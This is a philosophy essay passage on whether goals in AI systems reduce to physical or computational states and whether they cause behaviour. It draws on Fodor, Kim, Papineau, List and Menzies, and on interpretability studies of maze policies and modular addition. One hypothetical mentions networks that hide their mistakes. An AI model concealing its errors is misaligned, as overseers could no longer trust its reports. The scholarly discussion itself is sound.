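Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, thought that philosophers had confused two claims. Token physicalism is the claim that every event scientists talk about is a physical event. Reductionism also requires every kind of event in a special science to correspond to a kind in physics. A kind, here, is roughly a category that appears in a science's laws, and plenty of true descriptions don't pick one out. For example, many things have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such things.

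Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value and one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques, and Fodor thought that any physical description covering all of these would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". The interesting things that payments have in common, including the one Gresham's law describes, are not physical.

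A bridge law for payments would have to cover every form of money that anyone could invent, because laws apply to possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor imagines an immortal physicist who waits until the end of history and then finds a physical predicate that is true of all the payments ever made and nothing else. The match would be only a coincidence, because the predicate might not fit payments that could have been made but weren't.

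A reductionist could accept the list and call the whole list a physical property. Suppose money is always P₁, P₂ or P₃, and by physical law each leads to a corresponding result, P₁\*, P₂\* or P₃\*. It follows that whatever is P₁, P₂ or P₃ leads to P₁\*, P₂\* or P₃\*. Fodor accepts the inference but denies that its conclusion is a law. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat, but he does not think it is a third law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. He says that anyone who does count such a statement as a law can no longer define kinds as whatever appears in laws, and needs another account of them.

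The list also helps with exceptions, which caused trouble for Nagel's model. On Fodor's version, each realiser has its own physical law, and one of those laws may produce an unusual result. Suppose nearly all cheese-seeking networks can handle a large maze, but one has a filter that fails at that size. The generalisation about cheese-seekers then has an exception, which an engineer can explain from the weights, but the physical laws have none.

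Fodor concludes that psychologists would have work to do even if brains were visible on the outside of the head, because some important generalisations group together things that physicists have no reason to group. He presents this as an empirical claim and accepts that every kind could have turned out to match a physical kind. His case about minds relies partly on the possibility that machines could share a psychology with people. If they did, no neurological description would fit both, so the reductionist's thesis is "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation".

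### Kim on jade

Kim did not dispute that mental states have many realisers, but he thought Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. He compared pain with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose that people have examined millions of pieces of jade, all of them green, but the records show that every piece was jadeite. These pieces are excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence that nephrite is, so the generalisation "jade is green" is not projectible, even though each piece was a genuine instance of green jade.

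Kim traces the failure to the hidden "or". If evidence could spread across any disjunction, it would be far too easy to confirm claims. A thousand green emeralds are also a thousand green things that are emeralds or swans, so they would support the claim that everything that is an emerald or a swan is green, which implies that swans are green. Any kind can be split with an "or", since every emerald is either African or non-African, but Kim argues that African and other emeralds resemble each other in the ways that matter for prediction, while jadeite and nephrite do not.

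He thinks pain is in the same position as jade. Suppose psychologists establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This is true because of how human brains are wired, so we should not expect it of Martians whose brains work differently. The same would apply to goals. Suppose researchers test several hundred networks of one design and find that those with a certain goal also hide their mistakes. If the goal is like jade, the researchers have learned only about that design.

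Kim also argues from causal powers. Scientists sort things into kinds by what those things can cause. If an instance of pain can cause only what its physical realiser can, then pains with different realisers have different powers and belong to different kinds. Defining pain more abstractly, as the property of having some state that plays the pain role, doesn't avoid this problem. If exactly three states play the role, having a state that plays it is the same as being in one of those three states, so the definition again makes pain a list of physical states.

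This leaves what Kim calls local reductions, with one set of bridge laws for humans, another for reptiles and another for Martians. A science of human psychology is possible because people's brains happen to be similar enough. If they were not, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain, but the research might not be worth doing. For AI, local reduction would mean a separate science of goals for each architecture or, at worst, for each training run.

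*Emergence Unscathed* (McClamrock) rejects Kim's conclusion, and Fodor replied to Kim directly in his second article titled *Special sciences* (1997). Fodor agreed that jade is nothing more than jadeite or nephrite, so a discovery about one mineral need not carry over to the other. But he denied that pain is a disjunction in the way jade is. We pick out pains by what they do, and the list of possible realisers has no end. If pains in very different creatures turn out to have similar effects, generalisations about pain are projectible, however varied the realisers. Fodor did not claim to know why the world contains such regularities. *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer 2009) takes its title from the question Fodor asked in replying to Kim.

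Kim seems right that someone who has studied only one design has little reason to be confident that the findings hold for a very different one. But if predictions based on the first design hold for a second, and then for a third and a fourth, it would be odd to keep insisting that the category is like jade, a single name for two different minerals. We would still lack an explanation of why the predictions hold across such different designs.

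### Coincidence, selection and training

Papineau thinks that such agreement would be incredible without an explanation. He imagines that people who eat nothing but reheated Brussels sprouts always get inflamed ankles and knees. In one patient the cause is a virus, in another an excess of uric acid, in another a deficiency that wears away the cartilage, and so on. Two separate causes might be a coincidence, but nobody would accept an endless series of them. The sprouts story resembles the claim that the sight of an ice cream puts people into physically unrelated states, all of which happen to make them reach for it.

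Samples of a gas at the same temperature behave alike because they have the same mean kinetic energy, so temperature raises no such puzzle. Papineau adds that Fodor cannot avoid the problem by allowing exceptions, because even a tendency for physically unrelated states to have the same effect would need explaining.

Functionalists identify mental states by their causes as well as their effects, which raises the question of why states with the same cause also have the same effect. The question would not arise if "cheese-seeking" meant only "disposed to go to cheese", because all cheese-seekers would then go to cheese by definition.

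Papineau's own explanation is selection. Thermostats in water heaters come in many designs, which have nothing physically in common except that they turn off the heat when the water is hot enough. They share this effect because engineers chose each design for it. Papineau suggests that learning works similarly. It preserves whichever brain pathways produce a certain result, and since these start out differently in each person, people end up with different pathways that do the same job. In a note, he cites a case in which similar teaching brought neural networks with random starting conditions to the same high-level structure.

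He also points out that Gresham's law has an obvious psychological explanation, which is that people keep the money they trust and spend the money they don't. Economic kinds could therefore reduce to psychological kinds even if psychological kinds do not reduce to physical ones. Similarly, goals in AI systems might reduce to something computational but not to anything physical. Very different chips can carry out the same arithmetic, and Papineau's explanation fits this case exactly, because engineers designed all of the chips to do that arithmetic.

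Explanation by selection fits training fairly well too, even though there is usually no population of rival networks. The algorithm adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss or the reward, so the weights have their values partly because of the effect those values have on the score. Papineau thinks the process of selection must itself have a uniform physical explanation at some stage, or the puzzle would return. Training meets this condition easily if every run uses the same procedure on the same sort of machine.

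However, selection explains only the effects that were selected for. Suppose two maze networks were both trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. Training explains why both earn the reward in such mazes. But it rewarded corner-seeking about as well as cheese-seeking, so it gives us no reason to expect the two networks to behave alike once someone moves the cheese. If they do, something other than selection must explain it, perhaps their shared architecture or which patterns such networks learn most easily. This limit is serious because people who attribute goals to AI systems mostly want to know what the systems will do in new conditions.

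### Whether researchers can ignore the hardware and the weights

Even if Fodor is right, it may not follow that people who study goals can ignore what goes on inside a network. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call this further claim methodological autonomy and deny that multiple realisation supports it. They accept that, given some plausible premises, multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, the claim that mental kinds are not kinds in any lower-level science.

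They use chess to explain why. People play it with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, and no physical property makes something a pawn. A student of strategy can therefore ignore what the pawns are made of, but only because they already know the rules. Someone who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from the carved pieces. All the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move the same way. This clue is useful when it is present, even though coconuts might not provide it.

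Researchers who study a trained network are in the position of the person watching, since nobody wrote down the network's goals in advance. The cheese channels would be useful evidence about the maze network even if no other cheese-seeking network had any. McGrath and Russin use this point against Fodor. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks at best implement the symbolic structures psychologists already study, so psychologists can learn little from them. McGrath and Russin reply that psychologists have rarely specified those structures in full, so studying a network that implements one may reveal that the structure differs from what they had supposed.

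All the same, ecologists get on perfectly well without quantum mechanics, and Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, offers an account of why. The motion of the molecules in a kettle certainly affects whether the water boils. But once we know that the water is at 100 °C, under normal conditions, we learn nothing more about whether it will boil from the motion of particular molecules. Let A be the boiling, B the temperature and b the exact motion of the molecules. Then:

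- P(A | b) > P(A), so the motion of the molecules is relevant.
- P(A | B and b) = P(A | B), so it makes no further difference once we know the temperature.

In Robertson's terms, the temperature "screens off" the molecules. Sometimes the second equation holds only approximately, and specifying background conditions, such as normal air pressure, can often improve it. This kind of autonomy, unlike Fodor's, is compatible with reduction, because physicists can explain temperature by the motion of molecules and the temperature still screens off the molecules.

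Not every higher-level quantity does this. Robertson discusses total cholesterol, which correlates with heart disease. High-density cholesterol inhibits the disease and low-density cholesterol promotes it, so two people with the same total can face different risks, and doctors need to know the proportions. Goals could turn out to be like temperature or like total cholesterol, and in the maze network the goal of reaching the cheese looks more like cholesterol. Someone who knew only that the policy sought cheese would have wrongly predicted more than a quarter of the runs that Mini and colleagues collected, while someone who had the weights could have calculated the exact probability of every move.

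### Looking for a task in the raw weights

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise attempts to measure goals from behaviour and also test whether networks trained on the same task have similar weights. They trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that they treat as goals. Both tasks required separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained a probe, a second classifier, to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned.

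With enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that multiple realisation makes most pairs of goals indistinguishable. They say the probes may be at fault, but note that both a linear and a non-linear probe failed.

There are good reasons to suspect the probes anyway. The smallest linear network with a hidden layer, for example, multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. With weights of 2 and 3, it multiplies the input by 6, as it does with weights of −2 and −3, 1 and 6, or 12 and ½. Training can end at any of these pairs, depending on the random starting weights. The individual weights look unrelated, but their product is always 6, so multiplying them distinguishes these networks from ones that multiply by 10.

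A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so it cannot multiply one weight by another. If each pair of weights is just as likely to occur with both signs reversed, as it is with the usual random starts, each weight will average zero whichever task the network learned, and the probe will have very little information for telling the tasks apart. A non-linear probe could in principle learn to multiply, but in a larger network it would have to learn the right combination of many products from at most a thousand examples. The order of the hidden units adds a further difficulty, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units therefore has more than 10¹⁵⁷ equivalent arrangements.

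If the networks in the experiment had hidden layers, these facts could explain the result without multiple realisation in Fodor's sense. Much like mean kinetic energy, the product of the weights can't be read from any single part, but all the networks that do the same thing share it, and it explains why they do the same thing. If there were no hidden layers, the weights would define the boundary between the clouds directly, and it would be hard to explain why the probes failed unless both tasks required similar boundaries. In either case, the experiment does not establish that the networks lacked a common property. The tasks are also weak examples of goals, since a network that sorts points into two groups takes no steps towards anything.

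Two studies count against any general claim that we cannot tell from a network's weights what it has learned, though neither was about goals. Unterthiner and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained thousands of small image classifiers and predicted each one's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights, without running it. Eilertsen and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the Classifier*, inferred facts about how a network had been trained from a small portion of its weights.

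### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

A failed probe doesn't show whether two networks do the same job in different ways. To find out, researchers have to work out how each network does it. They have come closest with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The experiments use clocks with more hours, often a prime number such as 59 or 113. Researchers train small networks on some of the sums and test them on the rest.

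Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a trained network represents each number as a point on a circle. To add two numbers at angles x and y, it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, then finds the answer from the combined angle. It does this on several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each.

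Zhong and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) called this the clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different one. These networks take the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on x + y, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle (or pizza) that contains the midpoint.

Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by experiment. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between the two numbers is |cos((x − y)/2)| from the centre, which is almost zero when the numbers are nearly opposite each other. The midpoint's direction is then hard to read, so a pizza network has to rely on other circles, where the same two numbers are not opposite. A clock network does not have this weakness. Zhong and colleagues found that changing how the network used attention, a mechanism that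 adjusts how much each input counts, could change which algorithm it learned. This looked like multiple realisation one level above the weights, with two algorithms for the same task.

McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the difference is shallower than it seemed, because both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a whole number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates spaced roughly evenly around the clock, and only one candidate fits all the groups. McCracken and colleagues report this pattern in transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, and in simpler multilayer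 networks. They also predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that the number of circles a deep network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock.

Both accounts can be right, because the networks differ in how they combine two numbers on one circle but agree in how they combine the circles. The account based on remainders is more specific than a description that says only that both networks add correctly. It wouldn't fit a network that had memorised a table of sums, and it led to a prediction that could have failed. How much detail we can ignore depends on what we want to predict. The difference between clocks and pizzas matters for predicting which sums will give a network the most trouble, but not for predicting how many circles a larger network will need.

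### Whether large networks converge

There may be few good ways to do modular addition, so it isn't very surprising that small networks end up with related ones. It would be more surprising if large networks that learned from different kinds of data became alike. Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they do, because they all model the same world. They compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model and counted how many items the two lists shared. More capable language models matched the vision models better, but the best scores were only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement.

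Even this modest agreement may come partly from how researchers measure it. Gröger and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some common measures give larger networks higher scores for reasons unrelated to shared content. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared, but vision and language models still tended to match in which items were close neighbours.

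The best evidence of shared structure is for algorithms, and only on a narrow task. The evidence for shared representations is weaker. Neither algorithms nor representations are strictly physical, since the same network can run on different chips. A reductive physicalist could still accept a bridge from goals to algorithms, because engineers can explain how each chip carries out the arithmetic. But these studies do not supply that bridge, because they compare how networks calculate or represent things, and a goal also depends on what a system does with its representations. A father who is trying to beat his daughter at chess may see the board in the same way as a father who is trying to let her win. Likewise, two maze networks could locate the cheese and the corner by the same method, while one heads for the cheese and the other for the corner.

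## Whether goals cause behaviour or only their physical realisers do

When the maze policy reaches a fork and turns left towards the cheese, an engineer can calculate the probability of that turn from the network's weights and activations, without referring to cheese. People who say that the policy turned left because it was after the cheese mean to explain the turn, but the weights and activations already account for it, and it is hard to see what causal role remains for the goal. If none remains, the goal attribution may be a useful summary of the policy's behaviour, but it does not identify a cause.

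The same worry arises about people. We say that thirst makes someone go to the fridge, although neurons and muscles seem to cause the whole movement. The worry comes from an argument that physicalists use to support their own view.

### The causal argument for physicalism

Many philosophers consider the causal argument the most compelling one for physicalism, according to Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, who defends it against the charge that it is circular. Applied to goals, it runs as follows:

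1. Goals have physical effects, such as the movement of an arm or of a marker on a screen.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Therefore goals are not separate from the physical causes of their effects.

Philosophers call the second premise causal closure, or the completeness of physics. Papineau allows for chance by requiring only that physical causes fix the probability of each effect. The premise needs this allowance to cover the maze policy, because the policy's moves are partly random.

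To explain the third premise, Papineau imagines that someone shoots a man just as lightning strikes him. Either event alone would have killed him. A decision to raise one's arm and the firing of one's neurons do not seem to be related like that, since we don't think the arm would have gone up without the decision. The natural conclusion is that the decision and the firing are in some sense the same cause.

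Closure is an empirical claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) traces how scientists' views of it have changed. In the early seventeenth century, "mechanical philosophers" held that a body keeps a constant velocity unless other matter hits it, so a non-material mind could not affect how a body moves. Newton's physics allowed other forces, and his early followers accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. The conservation of energy, which physicists accepted in the mid-nineteenth century, implied that any such forces must obey strict laws. Twentieth-century physiologists then studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that required special mental or vital forces. The evidence is even stronger for computer chips, because engineers designed them using ordinary physics and nobody has needed a special force for goals to explain why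 a transistor switched.

The conclusion that goals are "not separate" from physical causes can mean two things. Papineau points out that if only strictly physical facts can cause physical effects, then having a goal must itself be a physical property. Non-reductive physicalists need a more generous view of causation, on which a fact that supervenes on physical facts, in a strong enough sense, also causes whatever those physical facts cause.

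### The exclusion argument

Kim argues that they can't have it. His exclusion argument adds two premises to closure and strengthens the ban on double causes:

1. Closure: if a physical event has a cause at a certain time, it has a physical cause at that time.
2. Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause at a certain time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, except in cases like the man struck by both bullet and lightning.
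3. Supervenience: the physical facts determine which goals a system has.
4. Distinctness: having a goal is not the same property as any physical property.
5. Therefore goals do not cause physical events.

In the maze, the left turn is a physical event, since a marker moves on a screen. By closure, it has a physical cause, and the obvious candidate is the state of the chip, which fixes the probability of the move. By supervenience, the chip's state (with its history, if that matters) also determines that the policy has the goal of reaching the cheese. But by distinctness, the goal is not the same thing as that state. The exception does not apply, because the goal and the chip's state are not independent as the bullet and the lightning are. By exclusion, the goal therefore did not cause the turn.

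Kim extends his argument to cases where one goal seems to cause another. For example, a chatbot's goal of pleasing a user might lead it to adopt the goal of finding out what the user likes. Kim holds that a higher-level state can be brought about only by bringing about a physical state that realises it, just as a headache can be relieved only by acting on the brain. The first goal would therefore have to cause a physical event, and the original argument would apply again. He compares mental states to the shadows of a moving car, which follow one another in a regular order although no shadow causes the next.

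Kim accepts that goals cause behaviour, but denies that they are distinct from their physical realisers. On his functional reduction, each instance of a goal is an instance of its realiser, so the policy's goal did cause the left turn. The argument is a problem only for those who hold that goals cause behaviour and are also irreducible.

The argument also casts doubt on causes other than goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that the same reasoning applies to every property that has many physical realisers, including those that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong somewhere, since we accept biological causes. Others answer that we still have to explain how such properties cause anything.

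If activations cause a system's behaviour and its goal does not, the same reasoning threatens the activations. They have many realisers too, since different chips can store the same number as different patterns of voltage. If a property causes nothing whenever its realiser is sufficient for the effect, then the voltages exclude the activations as causes just as the activations exclude the goal. A defender of activations could reply that on a particular chip each activation is identical to a pattern of voltage, but a defender of goals could also say that the goal is identical to its realiser.

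Non-reductive physicalists have several replies to the exclusion argument. Some hold that the two causes have different effects. When someone hails a taxi, the brain state explains the exact path of the arm, and the desire explains why the movement was a hailing. But the brain state, by producing that exact movement, also ensures that it is a hailing, so the hailing still seems to have two causes. Other philosophers hold that a mental property's causal powers are part of its realiser's powers. If Gus steps on Lilian's toe, then Gus hurts her and his foot hurts her, and nobody thinks that the two compete. A third group accepts that there are two causes but denies that this is objectionable. A constant coincidence between independent causes would be incredible, but a goal is not independent of its realiser.

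The last two replies are reasonable, since the exclusion principle is most convincing for causes that could occur without each other. But neither gives the goal any causal role that its realiser lacks. Some philosophers have therefore made the bolder claim that the higher-level state, rather than its realiser, is sometimes the cause.

### Proportional causes

Their claim draws on an idea that Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992, and The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) recounts his example. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. We can say that she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet. Everything scarlet is red, so the target's being scarlet was sufficient for her to peck, and by the exclusion principle scarlet should be the cause and red should not. Yablo thinks the cause is the target's being red, because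 that is proportional to the effect. Its being scarlet is too specific, since Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red.

Proportionality does not always favour the more general property. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would be the cause of her pecking and red would be too general. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give an example in which a candidate cause can be either too general or too specific. A drug comes in doses of 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and only doses of 150 mg or more cure the illness. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. The cause of the recovery is a dose of at least 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" is too general, because 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have worked.

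### Two tests for a cause

List and Menzies turn this idea into a pair of tests. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if both of these statements are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

Such statements are called counterfactuals, and they concern the situations most similar to the actual one. The first test can still fail when F and G have both occurred, because G must also occur in all the other nearby situations where F is present. In the drug example, "more than 50 mg" fails the first test and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second.

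Their main example comes from research by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded individual neurons in monkeys' brains. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for and was right 67.5% of the time. The program relied on average firing rates, and very different firing sequences can have the same average. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so. If it had lacked the intention, it would not have reached. If its neurons had fired in a slightly different sequence, it would still have had the intention and reached. The intention therefore passes both tests, but the exact sequence fails the second.

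A simplified maze shows how the tests apply to a goal. At one fork, the cheese is to the left, the top-right corner is to the right, and a third passage leads straight on. Three activation patterns, A, B and C, can each realise the goal of reaching the cheese. Which one occurs depends on irrelevant details of the picture, such as distant walls. Suppose that the policy always makes its most probable move, so that chance plays no part. All three patterns make the policy turn left, and without the goal it would turn right. This time pattern A occurs and the policy turns left.

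The goal passes both tests, because the policy would turn left with any of the three patterns and would turn right without the goal. Pattern A passes only the first test. If A had not occurred, the most likely reason is that a distant wall was in a different place. B or C would then have occurred, and the policy would still have turned left. So the goal caused the turn and pattern A did not, even though A was sufficient for it. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

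In a variant of this example, pattern C sends the policy straight on. When C occurs, it passes both tests as the cause of going straight on, because with A or B the policy would have turned left. The goal fails the first test, because the policy could easily have had the goal and turned left. Here the cause is at the lower level, as in Kim's argument.

On other runs in the altered maze, A occurs and the policy turns left. The goal fails the first test because of C, and A fails the second because of B. The less specific property of having either A or B passes both tests.

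| Case | Candidate cause | With it, would the move occur? | Without it, would the move not occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patterns lead left; A occurs | The goal | Yes | Yes |
| | Pattern A | Yes | No: B or C would also lead left |
| C leads straight on; C occurs | The goal | No: A and B lead left | Yes |
| | Pattern C | Yes | Yes |
| C leads straight on; A occurs | The goal | No: C leads straight on | Yes |
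| | Pattern A | Yes | No: B would also lead left |
| | Pattern A or B | Yes | Yes |

A goal and its realiser can also both be causes. This happens when the goal passes the tests but a small change in its realiser would stop the behaviour, so the realiser passes too. List and Menzies prove that this is the only way both can pass, and they call such a causal relation realisation-sensitive. When the behaviour would survive some small changes in the realiser, the relation is realisation-insensitive, and only the goal is a cause.

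If they are right, no general principle about causation can settle whether goals cause behaviour. That depends on how much a system's behaviour would change if a different physical state realised its goal, which researchers have to find out for each system.

### Applying the tests to a real network

To apply the tests, we have to decide which situations count as nearby. List and Menzies leave this to the context and to the practice of each science, but they argue that people generally expect a cause to still produce its effect when circumstances change modestly. They use two examples from David Lewis. In the first, a shot at point-blank range would kill the victim in almost any circumstances. In the second, a letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so a rival takes a post in a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter those descendants would never have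 lived, and so would never have died, yet we hesitate to say that the letter caused their deaths, because too many small changes would have broken the chain of events.

For a network, the relevant changes might be moving a distant wall, rounding the activations to fewer decimal places, or retraining from different random initial weights. A goal could count as a cause relative to the first two changes but not the third. Anyone who says that a network's goal causes its behaviour should therefore specify which changes would leave the behaviour the same.

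In the runs that Mini and colleagues collected, the real maze policy missed the cheese more than a quarter of the time. If it had the goal of reaching the cheese in all of those runs, the goal fails the first test as stated. List and Menzies consider only deterministic cases, though they think their account extends easily to probabilities. The goal would then only have to make reaching the cheese more probable than it would be without the goal. These runs can't establish even this, because none of them show the same network without the goal. To get a comparison, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the moves change.

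If we say that the policy had the goal only in the runs where it went to the cheese, the goal passes both tests, but only because we have defined it by the behaviour it was meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general form of this problem for functionalists. If being F is just being something that causes G, then "F causes G" means only that causes of G cause G. Davidson answered a similar objection by observing that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative but true. He is right, but an explanation needs to identify the cause in some other way, for example as "the lighting of the match". Researchers would likewise need to identify a goal from something other than the move they want to explain, such as behaviour in other mazes or the network's internal states.

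### Whether the tests favour irreducible goals

If the goal caused the left turn and pattern A did not, a physical event seems to have had no physical cause, contrary to closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that physicalists who say this are in danger of "sawing off the branch they are sitting on", because closure was their reason for being physicalists. It suggests that they replace closure with the weaker claim that earlier physical facts, together with the laws of nature, determine every physical effect or its probability. Pattern A determined the turn in this sense, whether or not it counts as the cause. The weaker claim still rules out a goal that acts on the chip from outside physics.

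A more serious problem for non-reductive physicalists is that a general cause need not be irreducible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* gives the example of temperature, which is general compared with the movements of particular molecules but still reducible. The three patterns in the first maze may likewise share an arithmetical property, such as a high total activation in certain channels. That total would pass both tests just as well as the goal does, and a reductionist could say that it is the goal. A reductionist could respond in the same way to the monkeys' average firing rates, which are properties of neurons. List and Menzies accept that some mental properties may turn out to be identical with their realisers. We can use their tests to decide how detailed a description of the cause should be, but not whether to give it in psychological or arithmetical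 terms.

The claim that the realiser is not a cause is also open to doubt. Pattern A was present and the network's later layers responded to it, so it sounds odd to deny that it helped cause the turn. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that there are counterexamples to Yablo's account and to any other on which mental states compete with their realisers, and prefers accounts without such competition. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that the exclusion problem depends on a biased conception of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on the distinction between sensitive and insensitive relations. A defender of goals loses little by giving up the claim that realisers are not causes, because they can answer the charge that goals do nothing by showing that the goal is a cause, even if the pattern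 is one as well.

### Causal control in AI systems

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies the two tests to AI. Free will, in List's sense, requires a system to be an intentional agent, to have alternatives and to have causal control over its actions. A system has causal control if its intentional states, such as beliefs and goals, are difference-making causes of those actions. For example, someone who intends to vote "yes" in a committee raises their arm at the right moment, and would not do so without the intention.

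He also describes causal control in terms of control variables, quantities that systematically change an outcome when someone changes them. Exact brain states are too detailed to play this role for human actions. Anyone who wants to change a colleague's vote does better to offer an argument than to interfere with neurons. For an AI system, the question is whether the control variables are always in the low-level algorithm or sometimes in the system's goals and representations. A route planner's goal is a control variable, because its programmers gave it a setting for the destination, and changing that setting changes the whole route. Nobody wrote such a setting into a learned system, but training may have produced something that works like one.

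List holds that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if we cannot explain it well otherwise, we have evidence that it really is one. Dennett sometimes treats this explanatory success as the definition of agency. For List it is only an indicator, just as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. On List's view, whether a system is an agent is a fact about the system that observers can get wrong.

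A chess computer is a test case for this view. We can say that it chooses the move it rates highest, or we can describe a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next. List thinks the second description explains its play equally well, so we should not credit it with free will, and he says the same of a thermostat. Yet if programmers changed how the computer scores positions, its moves would change systematically, so the scoring function looks like a control variable. List acknowledges in a note that if we need the scoring function to state the fixed rule, we may not have eliminated talk of choice. A system can therefore have something like a goal that makes a difference to its behaviour without meeting his standard for choice-making agency.

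List adds that the attribution may be warranted for an AI system so complex that explaining it in non-intentional terms is practically infeasible. But feasibility also depends on researchers' tools, and better tools might let them explain the same network without mentioning goals. Because List treats indispensability as evidence, he can say that the evidence would then be weaker without the facts having changed. He also defines desires independently of indispensability, as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. That definition leaves open what makes an activation pattern represent a state to be achieved rather than one that merely exists.

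### Whether making a difference is enough

Kim would probably reply that a goal can pass both tests and still cause nothing. He understands causation as production, in which one event generates another, and considers this in many ways a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. If B had occurred instead of A, B would have produced the turn. Some activation pattern produces the turn on every run, and saying that the goal made the difference means only that any of several patterns would have produced it.

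The car's first shadow fails the second test, because if someone removed it by shining a lamp on it, the car would still cast the second shadow. The shadows seem to support Kim because without the first there would presumably have been no second. But that inference relies on "backtracking", which List and Menzies do not allow: it reasons from the absence of an effect to the absence of its cause, and then to the absence of the cause's other effects. The goal differs from the shadow because nobody can remove it without changing whatever realises it, and if the change is large enough to remove the goal, the policy no longer turns left. Kim can reasonably reply that this is because we have changed the realiser. The experiment cannot decide between the two views, because on both of them the goal never occurs without a realiser.

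List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. Kim takes the idea from Elizabeth Anscombe, who leaves it undefined. If it means that the cause is reliably sufficient for the effect, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to become pregnant. List and Menzies also point out that controlled experiments test for difference-makers, and that people who want to influence an outcome need to know what makes a difference to it.

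Requiring production may also rule out ordinary mental causes. Russo (2016), in *Kim's dilemma*, argues that mental causation is not productive, because its underlying structure involves double prevention, in which one event stops something that would have stopped another. Computer chips raise a similar doubt. The voltage that switches a transistor on lets current from the power supply through, but supplies hardly any of that current itself. If production requires a cause to transfer something, such as energy, to its effect, it is doubtful that one activation produces the next.

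Kim is right, though, that counterfactual tests do not capture everything we mean by "cause". Neither the bullet nor the lightning passes the second test, since either would have killed the man without the other, yet they certainly killed him. List and Menzies set such cases aside, so their tests are more convincing as a sufficient condition for being a cause than as a necessary one. A goal that passes them can still be defended as a cause.

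Despite their disagreement over production, both views allow that the policy's goal can cause a left turn, either because the goal is identical with its realiser on that occasion or because it makes the difference to whether the turn happens. They disagree about whether cheese-seeking in general is a cause or, like "jade", only a name for different things. Experiments with patterns A, B and C would not settle this, because behaviour that persists through small changes of realiser may not persist in another architecture.

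## What makes an outcome a success or a failure for the system

Suppose experiments establish that some state of the maze network causes its left turns. We still would not know what that state is a goal *for*, and so which runs count as successes. A bridge law for goals would have to supply the standard for success as well as the cause. Davidson believed that no strict law could do this for beliefs and desires.

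### Davidson and the norm of rationality

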